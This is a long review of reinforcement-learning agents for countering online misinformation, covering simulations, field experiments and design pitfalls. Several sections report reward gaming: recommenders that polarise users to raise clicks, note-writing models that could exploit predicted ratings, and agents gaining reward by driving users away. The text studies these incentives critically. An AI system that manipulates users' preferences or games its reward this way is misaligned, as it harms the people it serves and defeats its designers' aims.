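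Lomasto, Camoia and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation*, give a "Super-Agent", which could represent a public agency, a choice of four actions:

- Warning tells some or all users that a story lacks reliable evidence. From then on, each time a story is about to change a warned user's opinion, chance decides whether it succeeds.
- Reiterating shows selected users accurate news again and again, up to as many times as they have neighbours in the network.
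- Forcing makes the best-connected users hold the accurate opinion for the rest of the simulation, whatever they hear.
- Observing does nothing.

The false story starts in an echo chamber, a group whose members have many links to one another and few to anyone else. The Super-Agent receives data on how many people are spreading the story, what the average opinion is and which believers have the most influence. It uses deep Q-learning to choose an action. Lomasto and colleagues picked this method after it did better in early trials than methods that adjust a policy directly.

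The simulator's rules largely determine what such an agent can learn. Lomasto and colleagues describe a warning as making people harder to influence in general, so it may also stop believers from accepting a correction. They compare forcing, which can't fail in the simulation, to the work of trusted sources such as online newspapers, but a newspaper can only publish accurate reports, which people may not believe. If forcing turned out to be the best action in such a simulation, a real agency would have no way to do it.

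### Writing the correction

The methods described so far treat all corrective posts as equally good, but reinforcement learning can also improve their text. The policy is then a language model, the state is the false post plus the part of the reply already written, and each action adds another word or part of a word. The reward comes when the reply is complete.

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (2023), He, Ahamad and Kumar took this approach by training a model to answer false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The model gets a higher reward for replies that are polite, contradict the claim and give facts, as long as they are also fluent and relevant. Xu and colleagues mention the paper as an example of corrections for individuals.

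The way a designer combines these qualities into a reward affects which replies the agent learns to write. Suppose the reward is the sum of scores between 0 and 1 for politeness, refutation and evidence. A courteous reply that barely disagrees might get 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, or 1.6 in total. A blunt reply that clearly rejects the claim might get 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, or 1.5. The agent would learn to write the first kind. Requiring a minimum score for refutation would solve this, but a program still has to calculate the scores, and it can recognize a factual tone more easily than it can check whether a reply is true.

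X has let AI systems write Community Notes since 2025, and human raters decide which of their notes appear. These systems don't need reinforcement learning, because a general-purpose language model with web search can draft a note without special training.

Li, De and colleagues proposed using the raters' judgements as a reward in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), and called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. The reward depends on the same agreement across political lines that a note needs in order to appear. Suppose ten people on the left and ten on the right rate two notes, and each note gets 14 favourable ratings. If all ten on the left and four on the right like the first note, X's scoring system attributes part of its success to politics. If seven on each side like the second, it gets a higher score. A note-writing model trained on such scores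 is rewarded for avoiding partisan wording, which it wouldn't be if it were trained on likes.

One difficulty is that a language model can write thousands of notes in the time it takes volunteers to rate a few. A designer could train another model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward, but the note-writing model might then learn phrases that raise the predicted ratings and not the real ones. Another problem is that, if the note-writing model can choose which posts to answer, it will get more reward for correcting uncontroversial falsehoods. People on both sides will readily agree that a photograph of a shark on a flooded motorway is fake, but they are less likely to agree about a false claim that helps one party.

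## Has it worked on real people?

Only one live test of such an agent seems to exist, in the 2017 paper by Farajtabar and colleagues. In November and December 2016, five Twitter accounts each posted about machine learning five times a day, at random times. The researchers used these two months of activity to fit their Hawkes model to a network of 1,894 real users. In the test that followed, two of the accounts stood in for spreaders of false news and kept posting as before, while the agent decided how often the other three posted.

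None of the posts was false, so there was nothing to correct. The test could show whether an agent can steer exposure, but not whether exposure to accurate posts changes what people believe. Using a single subject did help, because "corrective" accounts posting about a more popular subject might have got more retweets whatever the agent did.

Each policy ran for ten stages of 12 hours. After each stage, the program collected the users' retweets from the last two stages and calculated new posting rates. Farajtabar and colleagues compared the agent with their 2016 campaigning method, with random posting rates, and with a rule that favoured accounts close to users who had seen many "false" posts. The agent did best on both rewards. Its correlation reward was about 5 higher than the 2016 method's, which came second. On the difference reward, the mean squared gap between the two exposures was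 about 7, or a typical gap of about 2.6 posts per user. For comparison, the two stand-in accounts together made about five posts per stage, so someone who followed only them would have had a gap of about five.

This is weak evidence for the learning algorithm. Farajtabar and colleagues describe only one five-day run of each policy, and because retweets come in bursts, a single popular post could have changed the ranking. The agent also posted more by day than at night, while the other policies did the opposite. The researchers think this may partly explain its success. If so, simply posting mostly by day might have worked about as well.

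The estimates behind the agent's decisions must have been rough. The model has over 25,000 numbers to estimate, one for each follower link and each user, but the five accounts made only about 1,500 posts in the two months. Even with the retweets, most links probably had very few events to learn from. The agent also reacted slowly. With 12-hour stages and a decay rate of 0.1 per hour, on average 42% of the retweets that a post directly triggers happen before the agent can respond.

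The researchers also didn't know who had seen the posts. They calculated exposure from follower links and from retweets within the network. The reward excluded retweets by people outside the network, though these sometimes outnumbered the retweets within it because hashtags let people find posts by accounts they don't follow.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulations provide more data but are further from real life. Farajtabar and colleagues ran each policy 50 times in each of ten random networks of 300 users, 20 of whom spread false posts. The agent did best, beating a random policy by about 20%. The 2016 method came second, and a plan fixed in advance came roughly third, ahead of two rules based on users' positions in the network. Adjusting to what users did therefore helped.

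The agent's lead grew with the size of the network, the number of accounts it could pay and the length of the stages. It shrank as the network became denser. If everybody follows everybody, a post reaches the same people no matter who publishes it, so the agent gains nothing by choosing accounts carefully. Real networks are sparse, which favours the agent. The Twitter network had 0.7% of all possible links, compared with 2% in the simulations.

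But each simulated user followed about six others at random, so hardly anyone can have had more than 15 followers. On a real platform, a few accounts have millions of followers, and people with similar views tend to follow the same accounts. The people who see the most false posts may follow hardly anyone who would publish a correction, whereas in a random network they are as easy to reach as everyone else. The simulated agent also had the correct influence strengths, because it used the same model that generated the posts.

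The simulations also leave out whether people look at their feeds. Suppose the accounts that B follows publish four false posts in the evening and four corrective ones during the night, all within one 12-hour stage. B's simulated exposures to false and corrective posts are equal, so the difference reward is at its maximum. But if B is online only in the evening, B sees the four false posts and none of the corrections.

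Later researchers have mostly stayed with simulators, partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 Xu and colleagues called it immoral to spread fake news among real users, even for research. But a campaign could run a live test without doing so, by adding corrective posts to conversations where false posts are already circulating and leaving other conversations alone for comparison. The remaining ethical worry is that the corrections themselves could do harm, and experiments on real people have found some signs of this.

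### Do corrective posts make up for false ones?

An agent that matches exposures relies on the assumption that a corrective post does about as much good as a false post does harm. There is decent evidence that corrections do some good. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) reports that fact-checks and other corrections reduce mistaken beliefs about subjects such as climate change and public health, whether people see them before or after the false claim. The paper treats whether corrections also work for elections as a separate question.

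Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts at the top of an imitation Facebook feed. Depending on the group, these were fact-checks, tips on how to judge the news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows how average ratings differed from those of a control group, and a dash means there was no statistically clear effect.

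| What people saw | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
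| News coverage that explains how limited the problem is | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |
| News coverage without this context | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |

In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically clear, although they mostly pointed the same way. Hoes and colleagues suggest this may be because the sample there was younger.

How much the side effect matters depends on how many of the claims people see are false. In the United States, fact-checks focused on who made the claim reduced belief in false claims by 0.35 and belief in true ones by 0.11. If they had the same effect on everything a person read, the gain would outweigh the loss only if at least 23% of the claims were false. For news coverage without context, the break-even point would be 47%. Hoes and colleagues make a similar argument without these figures, warning that far-reaching fact-checking may do more harm than good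 because most people come across much more reliable news than misinformation.

The results for fact-checks are more encouraging than this suggests. Both kinds of fact-check made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones, and the kind focused on the claim itself had no clear effect on their belief in true claims. A campaign of corrective posts could copy that style. In Poland, though, it was the claim-focused kind that raised doubts about true claims, so the better choice may depend on the country.

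When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared, so a campaign might have to keep repeating its corrections. None of the rewards based on exposure accounts for this fading, because they count posts rather than measure what people remember. The experiment also doesn't show how many corrective posts are needed to offset one false post, because every treatment group saw the same number of posts.

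### How people react to a public correction

Some corrections are public replies to whoever shared the false story. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) tested such replies on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the team set up bot accounts that looked like real people, each with at least 1,000 followers and at least three months old. When a user had shared one of 11 false articles, a bot politely replied that the article might not be true and linked to a fact-check.

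Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan and about 3% more toxic, but the tweets they wrote themselves didn't change. People usually think less about retweets than about their own tweets, so the team suspects that a public correction shifts attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. The effect was slightly larger when the bot seemed to support the same party as the user, so hostility between the parties doesn't explain it.

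These effects are small, and the experiment didn't measure what other readers learned from the replies. The replies came an average of about 81 days after the original tweet, according to notes on the study at 1Cademy (2021), so people may react differently to the quick replies that an automated agent could send. But retweets are among the events that spread false stories in a Hawkes model. If corrections make the corrected user's retweets worse, the assumption that corrective posts don't affect false ones is wrong, and corrections could help false stories spread. Debunkers might therefore do better to post corrections to their own followers than to reply to individuals. Another practical problem is that the bots' accounts were suspended after they had sent 1,586 replies, according to the same notes.

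Private reminders seem to work better than public corrections. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports two field trials of advertisements that reminded people to think about accuracy. The Facebook trial had 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the advertisement reduced the probability of sharing more in the following hour by 2.6%. For every 1,000 of them who would have shared misinformation in that hour without the advertisement, about 974 still did. In the Twitter trial, 75,763 users could receive three such advertisements a day for more than a week, and the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%.

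These improvements are small, but the advertisements are cheap, and running them doesn't require anyone to identify individual false posts. An agent could schedule reminders much as it would corrective posts, but it would need a different reward because reminders don't change anyone's exposure to corrective posts.

### Learning from platform records

Estimating the effects of posts from platforms' existing records is cheaper than running experiments, but it can mislead because recommendation systems show people what they already like. Suppose there are 100 opponents and 100 supporters of a vaccine, and false posts about it reach 80 of the opponents and 20 of the supporters. Whether or not they see these posts, 70% of opponents and 10% of supporters post something negative about the vaccine. Then 58% of the people who saw the false posts post something negative, compared with 22% of those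 who didn't, even though the false posts had no effect.

Zhang, Cao and Liu try to remove this bias in *Counterfactual Neural Temporal Point Process for Estimating Causal Influence of Misinformation*. They train one neural network to summarize each user's history and a second to predict from the summary which posts the user engaged with. The first network learns to produce summaries that make this prediction impossible. If it succeeds, people with similar summaries can be compared almost as if chance had decided what they saw. The estimated effect of a post is the difference between what a user is expected to write after engaging with it and what they would be expected to write otherwise.

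When applied to real posts about COVID-19 vaccines, this method found that misinformation made people feel more negative about the vaccines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help direct clarifications to the users most affected by misinformation. The same approach might measure the clarifications' effect, but it would still have to infer people's beliefs from their posts.

### A learning algorithm that chose interventions for real people

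One experiment did let a learning algorithm choose interventions for real people, although it measured what they wanted to share and not what they saw in their feeds. It is described by Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. They recruited 15,292 people through Facebook advertisements. A chatbot showed each person two true and two false posts about COVID-19 and asked whether they wanted to share them publicly or in a private message. After an intervention, it showed four new posts and asked again. The score for each person was

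Y = −M + 0.5T

where M is the number of times the person wanted to share a false post after the intervention, and T is the same for true posts. With two posts of each kind and two ways to share them, both numbers run from 0 to 4. Wanting to share everything gives −2 and wanting to share nothing gives 0. An intervention could therefore raise the score by putting people off sharing anything, much as the corrections in the survey experiments made people doubt true and false claims alike.

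The algorithm was a contextual bandit, and it made the choices only in the first stage, for 4,761 people. It chose among 40 combinations of eight kinds of message to the user and five ways of marking false posts, where both the eight and the five included doing nothing. It used Thompson sampling, so if the data so far implied a 60% probability that an option was best for people like the current participant, the algorithm chose that option about 60% of the time. Each option also had a minimum probability of being chosen, which kept the algorithm from dropping any of them too early.

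The algorithm made no detectable difference to the people in this stage. Their average score was −0.445, and Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that it would have been −0.456 if people had been equally likely to get each option. The difference of 0.011 is much smaller than its margin of error of about 0.065. The researchers suspect that the algorithm favored options that looked good by chance before it had enough data. This is plausible, since 4,761 people were spread over 40 options, an average of only 119 per option.

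The second stage tested the most promising interventions on 10,531 new people, this time with random assignment and no further learning. Neither warning labels on false posts nor related articles from reliable sources shown next to them had any effect on what people wanted to share. The result for the articles is the most relevant to corrective posts, because they gave people the kind of matched exposure that the 2017 rewards are meant to produce. But it concerns only sharing, and the articles may still have changed what some people believed.

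Asking people to judge whether an unrelated post was accurate worked better. When the chatbot asked this first, the proportion of false posts they wanted to share fell by 2.3 percentage points from about 47%. That is a relative reduction of 4.9%, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 9%.

Offer-Westort and colleagues also used the first-stage data to build a policy that picked a message for each person. It would have given 83% of second-stage participants the accuracy question, so there was little personalization. A second policy was limited to the accuracy question and Facebook's tips for spotting false news, and the message it picked depended heavily on the details of the analysis. In the January 2023 working paper, *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa*, this policy would have given 60% of people the tips. In the final version, which uses slightly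 different samples, it would have given 79% the accuracy question.

The participants had volunteered and knew they were in a study. They reported which posts they wanted to share but didn't share them, because letting them spread false posts would have been unethical. The algorithm also had an easier task than an agent running a corrective campaign, because it made one decision per person and learned the result within minutes, and participants didn't influence one another.

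Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, used the data from both stages to see how soon one could tell which messages worked. Molitor compared eight policies, seven that each give everybody a single message and one that gives no message. For each policy, the method calculates a range that is very likely to contain the policy's true average score, however often somebody checks the results. A policy drops out when its whole range lies below that of another policy. For example, a policy with a range of 0.50 to 0.56 drops out if another policy's range is 0.57 to 0.63.

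The experiment ruled out a training video and tips from a fact-checking organisation as candidates for the best policy after about 1,000 people, and a prompt about emotions after about 4,000. It took about 13,000 people, most of the experiment, to rule out sending no message. The accuracy question, Facebook's tips and a pledge had not been ruled out by the end. For the pledge, this is not strong evidence in its favour, because nobody received it in the second stage and Molitor's method requires every option to keep some chance of being chosen.

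These numbers suggest that an agent would need a very large number of real users to learn a corrective campaign from scratch. The campaign's effects would probably be just as small, but they would arrive later and be harder to trace to a particular post. A Hawkes model reduces the amount of data needed, but only if its assumptions about how people respond are right. Molitor's method also assumes that a message works equally well throughout the study, but people may get tired of daily reminders.

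### Who sees the false posts

Hoes and colleagues cite research showing that the average citizen is very unlikely to come across misinformation. If that is right, a minority of users must account for most of the exposure. A large number of shares doesn't mean that almost everybody sees false news. Farajtabar and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the last three months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, Facebook users shared false stories favouring one of the candidates 37 million times. That total could come from 37 million people who each shared one story, or from one million who each shared 37.

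This makes a single target for everyone a poor choice. Suppose five of 100 users see 20 false posts each and the rest see none. The average is one false post per user, so a designer might aim for one corrective post per user. Then 95 of the 100 corrective exposures would go to people who had seen nothing false, and the difference reward would be −19, hardly better than the −20 for doing nothing. Giving all 100 exposures to the five users, 20 each, would raise the reward to 0. It would also spare the other 95 users corrections that might make them doubt true news.

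People also react differently to the same exposure. In the second stage of the Kenyan and Nigerian experiment, everyone saw the same number of false posts. Among those who received no intervention, people with low digital literacy were 24% more likely than others to want to share them, and men were 19% more likely than women. An agent that only counts exposures would treat all these people alike.

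Finding the right people is easier than reaching them, since they may not follow any accounts that publish corrections. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to change this with advertisements on X, in a field experiment with 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements asked them to follow either a health institution or a health influencer, in neutral words or with an appeal to their independence. The advertisements didn't change whom people followed. A platform could still put corrective posts into these users' feeds, but an outside campaign would have to recruit debunkers from the accounts these users already follow.

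## What can go wrong even with good intentions?

False posts make up a small part of what most people see, so even a low rate of labelling errors can do a lot of damage, because most of the posts labelled false may be accurate. Suppose 30 of every 10,000 posts are false. A classifier catches 27 of them but also labels 5% of the accurate posts, about 499, as false. Of the 526 posts it labels false, 95% are accurate. For half of the labelled posts to be false, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one accurate post in 370.

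Agents that send out corrective posts, including the one Xu and colleagues trained in 2022, treat these labels as correct. With the classifier above, a user who sees 200 accurate posts and no false ones appears to have seen ten false ones. A user who sees 20 accurate posts and five false ones appears to have seen 5.5. Under the correlation reward, showing a correction to the first user therefore counts nearly twice as much as showing one to the second, even though the first has seen nothing that needs correcting. Any post that rebutted the accurate ones would itself be misinformation.

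People could check every flagged post before the agent acts, but they would have to check nearly 20 posts for each false one they found, which would delay corrections. It would take less work to replace each label with a probability and add the probabilities to estimate exposure. This requires little new mathematics, because the correlation reward needs only the expected number of false posts, and in the difference reward, uncertainty about the labels adds a penalty that corrective posts can't change. But ten posts that each have a 5% probability of being false would then count as much as one with a 50% probability. A corrective post usually answers only one claim, and a correction to any one of the ten would have a 95% chance of being unnecessary.

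A cut-off on the probability that a post is false would avoid this. If an unnecessary correction does a third as much harm as a necessary one does good, correcting a post is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 25%. In the example, a flagged post has only a 5% chance of being false, so the agent shouldn't act on the classifier's flag alone. The drawback is that many false posts would go uncorrected.

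Expert verification is expensive, so Sharma, He and colleagues try to do without labels in *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation*. They give each link between two users one probability of passing on a true story and another of passing on a false one, and estimate both from unlabelled records of who shared what. Suppose B shares 30% of A's false stories and 10% of A's true ones. When B shares one of A's stories, the odds that it is false triple. If the probability was 50% before, it rises to 75%, but if it was 0.3%, it rises only to 0.9%.

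About half the stories in the two Twitter datasets were false, which makes the task much easier than on a real platform. The method also can't classify a story until it has spread, and it sorts stories into two groups without identifying which group is false. In these datasets, though, false stories had longer average gaps between posts than true ones, which is further evidence against the 2017 model's assumption that people influence each other equally whether a story is true or false.

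### Accurate posts that mislead

Even perfect labels can miss most of the harm. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines that US Facebook users saw in early 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed people headlines from 130 stories in randomized experiments and measured how the headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 links and combined these predictions with the number of views.

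Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they got only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports estimates that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. One newspaper headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The story was true, but the headline suggested that the vaccine had caused the death, which nobody had established.

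These totals are predictions about what people intended to do, so they are uncertain, but the difference is very large. An agent that matched corrective posts to flagged ones would have missed almost all of this harm.

A designer could instead reward the agent for countering the posts with the largest estimated effect, true or false. The agent would then also work against accurate warnings about side effects, because the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes the conflict between free expression and fighting misinformation as a question "with no straightforward solution". Corrective posts make the conflict less severe than removal would, since they can add what a headline leaves out, such as how rarely vaccinated people die, but somebody still has to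 decide which accurate stories need such an addition.

### Emotional tone as a proxy

The recommender that Pagan and colleagues designed avoids labels by penalizing emotional posts. Their language model rates each statement from 0 to 1 for fear, disgust, anxiety and shock, each with a weight of 0.15, and for negativity and subjectivity, each with a weight of 0.2. Suppose an accurate report of an epidemic gets 0.9 for fear, anxiety and negativity, 0.8 for shock, 0.5 for disgust and 0.1 for subjectivity, for a weighted total of 0.67. A false claim about a cure, written in the style of a medical journal, might get 0.1 on every measure and so 0.1 overall. A recommender with a target intensity of 0.22 would choose the false claim because its score is closer to the target.

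The recommender's effect on users' moods can also build up over time. Suppose everybody is like the user in the earlier example, whose emotional intensity fell from 0.8 to 0.52 after one calm post. With a penalty strength of 2.5, the first recommended post has an intensity of 0.23. This calms people, so the next post is even calmer. If the recommender can always find a post of the right intensity, users' average emotional intensity falls below 0.2 within five steps and settles at about 0.1. Pagan and colleagues regard this shift as moderation. It may be welcome on an ordinary day, but people who need to leave a flooded town shouldn't be that calm.

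A platform could use emotional tone only to decide which posts fact-checkers review first, but the method was supposed to avoid the need for fact-checkers. The platform could also exempt established news outlets from the penalty, but the misleading headline about the doctor came from one of those outlets.

### Making users easier to satisfy

A recommender rewarded for each click can improve its score by predicting users' tastes better or by making its users easier to predict. It may do the latter by changing what people like or by driving away those whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, because the algorithm alters the data it will later receive.

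*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated this with political news. A Q-learning agent made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, and earned a reward for each click. The simulated users were designed to become more partisan when shown articles from the other side, which made them more likely to click on articles from their own side. With left-wing users, the agent spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out their views. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrists what they already liked.

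Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the agent instead recommends eight right-wing articles and 22 left-wing ones, the right-wing articles get 0.8 clicks on average, so the left-wing ones need 11.2 to match that total. The agent therefore gains clicks if showing the right-wing articles raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles above 51%. In the actual simulation, a simple policy without this strategy performed about as well, but repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy.

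Kasirzadeh and Evans blame the combination of rewarding engagement and planning ahead. An agent that considers only the next click has no reason to give it up for later ones, but making an agent short-sighted is harder than it seems. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one choice lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. Learners that counted only the current reward almost never made this choice. They often made it when an outer program repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, because learners that had made the sacrifice earlier were now scoring well. A company could produce the same effect by testing many short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeping the most successful.

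In their simulated news service, the outer program made recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. Users drifted towards a single type within a few hundred steps. This simulation assumed that seeing an article makes people more interested in its subject, just as Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarize. The experiments therefore show that agents exploit such effects where they exist, but not how strong the effects are in real people.

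### When the reward is exposure instead of clicks

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a 2020 paper, gives two conditions for an agent to have an incentive to control opinions: what the agent shows must influence opinions, and opinions must influence its reward. The 2017 agent's simulator doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't model opinions and keeps people's habits fixed. An agent that kept learning from real users could meet both, since people's views affect what they share, which affects other people's exposure.

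| Reward | Change in users that would raise it |
|---|---|
| Clicks | Stronger and more predictable tastes |
| Difference reward | Steadier posting, or leaving the platform |
| Correlation reward | More sharing of both false and corrective posts |
| Few believers at the end | Changed beliefs, which is the stated aim |
| Recommendations that are calm but match moods | Calmer moods |

The difference reward penalizes unpredictability. In the earlier example with one account, most of the expected squared gap of 99 came from chance. An agent that got people to post more regularly could therefore increase its reward much more than one that only matched the averages. It could also increase its reward by driving people away. A user who sees three more false posts than corrective ones in each stage subtracts 9 per stage before averaging, while a user who gets tired of corrections and closes the account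 subtracts nothing. Under the correlation reward, someone who leaves contributes nothing, so the agent has no incentive to drive anyone away.

Nobody has shown an exposure agent doing any of this, and reinforcement learning may have only modest effects on real platforms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of YouTube's system changed watch time by less than 1%, though watch time doesn't measure opinions. The risk could grow as simulators improve. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator whose predictions change with a user's past ratings, and tests policies in it over ten rounds. The simulator can't predict human behaviour with certainty, according to the paper. An agent trained in such a simulator could learn that early recommendations affect later reactions, which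 the 2017 agent had no way to discover.

### Limits on influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest defining some changes in preferences as safe and penalizing departures from them. They use random recommendations to approximate how people would change without a recommender. Their agent's reward gives equal weight to how well an item suits the user's current preferences, their original ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

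In a simulation designed to reward manipulation, an agent rewarded only for engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their original ones. With the new reward, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, so engagement fell by 30%. A platform can't observe people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the policies correctly, but it gave one manipulative policy a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. An audit based on such a model could therefore identify the worse policy but still greatly overrate it.

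Random recommendations would be a questionable standard for a corrective campaign, because a random feed also contains false posts and few people would choose to read such a feed. Penalizing every change the agent causes in users would also discourage it from correcting their mistaken beliefs.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the agent's incentive to change people instead of penalizing the change. In one of their examples, an agent gets an ice cream sooner if it first pushes someone off the path into a river. They calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing. A corrective campaign using this method would calculate exposure as if people's sharing habits had developed without the agent. The agent would then gain nothing by driving users away, but it would also get no credit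 for persuading people to stop sharing hoaxes.

In a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, this method slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them. An agent can therefore change people even when it has no incentive to, as the PolicySim agent did with opinions on anti-abortion legislation. The calculation also requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, which experiments alone can't provide for effects that last more than one step.

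To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it, users' interests drifted more slowly at first but further in the end.

None of these methods settles whose preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that people may judge the same event differently before and after an AI system has influenced them. Suppose a user finds corrections annoying in January but is grateful for them by June. An agent that maximizes satisfaction in June would be right to keep showing corrections, even if the user is grateful only because the agent wore down their resistance.

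Comparing users with a holdout group, whose members get no interventions for several months, would show some of these changes in real people. But the holdout group's members wouldn't get the corrections, and the group has to be large. If 2% of users share a false post in a given week and the campaign reduces this to 1.9%, the platform needs over 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The campaign can also affect people in the holdout group, because they see what their friends in the campaign share. Holding out whole communities would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent groups to compare. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) adds that live experiments are often short and limited by platforms' policies, so they may miss slow changes.

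### Opponents who adapt

People who spread false posts on purpose can react to a campaign against them. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened after Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, comparing activity on 216 pages and 100 groups until February 2022 with earlier trends. Antivaccine pages published about half as many posts as expected, and antivaccine groups about a third as many. But engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) didn't clearly fall on the pages, and in the groups it was 33% higher than expected. Links to the less strictly moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab roughly tripled.

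In this study, an agent that estimates exposure by counting posts would have recorded a large success, even though people engaged with the material as much as before. The study concerns removal. Corrective posts give spreaders less reason than removal does to move elsewhere, but they do give spreaders a reason to mislead the agent.

Suppose an attacker sets up 50 fake accounts that follow one another, and each publishes 20 false posts in a stage. Each account is then exposed to 1,000 false posts. Under the correlation reward, showing one corrective post to a fake account counts as much as showing one to each of 250 real users who have seen four false posts each. The attacker can also choose whom the fake accounts follow, and so direct the campaign's money to a particular debunker, who may be an accomplice.

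Counting no more than ten false posts per user would make this attack a hundred times less effective, though real users who see more than ten would get no extra priority. Ignoring new accounts would also help, but would leave out genuine newcomers. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists protection against artificial amplification by bots and coordinated campaigns among the field's open problems.

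Attackers can also report accurate stories as false. Giving less weight to people whose earlier reports proved wrong makes this harder, but somebody has to check those reports, and new users' reports count for little. A patient attacker could earn a good record by reporting obvious hoaxes. Classifying stories by how they spread, as Sharma and colleagues do, avoids relying on reports, but coordinated accounts could share a false story with the same timing as a true one.

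Ordinary users may also resist being steered. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. A count of posts delivered wouldn't show whether people were ignoring the corrective ones.

### Unequal treatment

An agent can treat people differently according to their politics even without data on their political affiliation. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their agent only counts of recommendations and clicks, and it still learned to sort users into left and right. It used the same strategies on simulated users that were not part of its training. Removing political affiliation from the agent's data is therefore not enough, because clicks or the accounts people follow can serve as proxies for it.

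Labeling errors can also cause unequal treatment. Suppose each user sees 200 accurate posts and one false one, and the classifier catches every false post. If it also mislabels 2% of accurate posts from left-wing sources and 8% from right-wing ones, people who read only left-wing sources will appear to have seen five false posts, while people who read only right-wing sources will appear to have seen 17. An agent that matches the number of corrections to these apparent exposures would send the second group more than three times as many, even though both groups saw the same amount of misinformation.

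The platform could measure the classifier's errors separately for each group and correct for them. To do this, it would have to record or infer people's political views, which would give it profiles that many people don't want it to have. It could collect less data by using a sample of volunteers who state their politics, but volunteers may read different things from everyone else.

Even if the labels were correct, it would still be unclear what equal treatment means. If people in one group see four times as many false posts as people in another, matching corrections to false posts gives the first group four times as many corrections. Giving everybody the same number would avoid this but, like any single target, would send many corrections to people who don't need them.

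## Could the same system spread propaganda?

Whoever supplies the labels can turn a corrective campaign into propaganda without changing the algorithm. The equations contain two streams of posts and a reward, but no term for whether a post is true. Agents like the one Goindani and Neville designed take their labels as given. If a ministry labels accurate reports about a corrupt minister as false and its own denials as true, the agent will spread the denials as efficiently as it would have spread corrections.

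### Exchanging the labels

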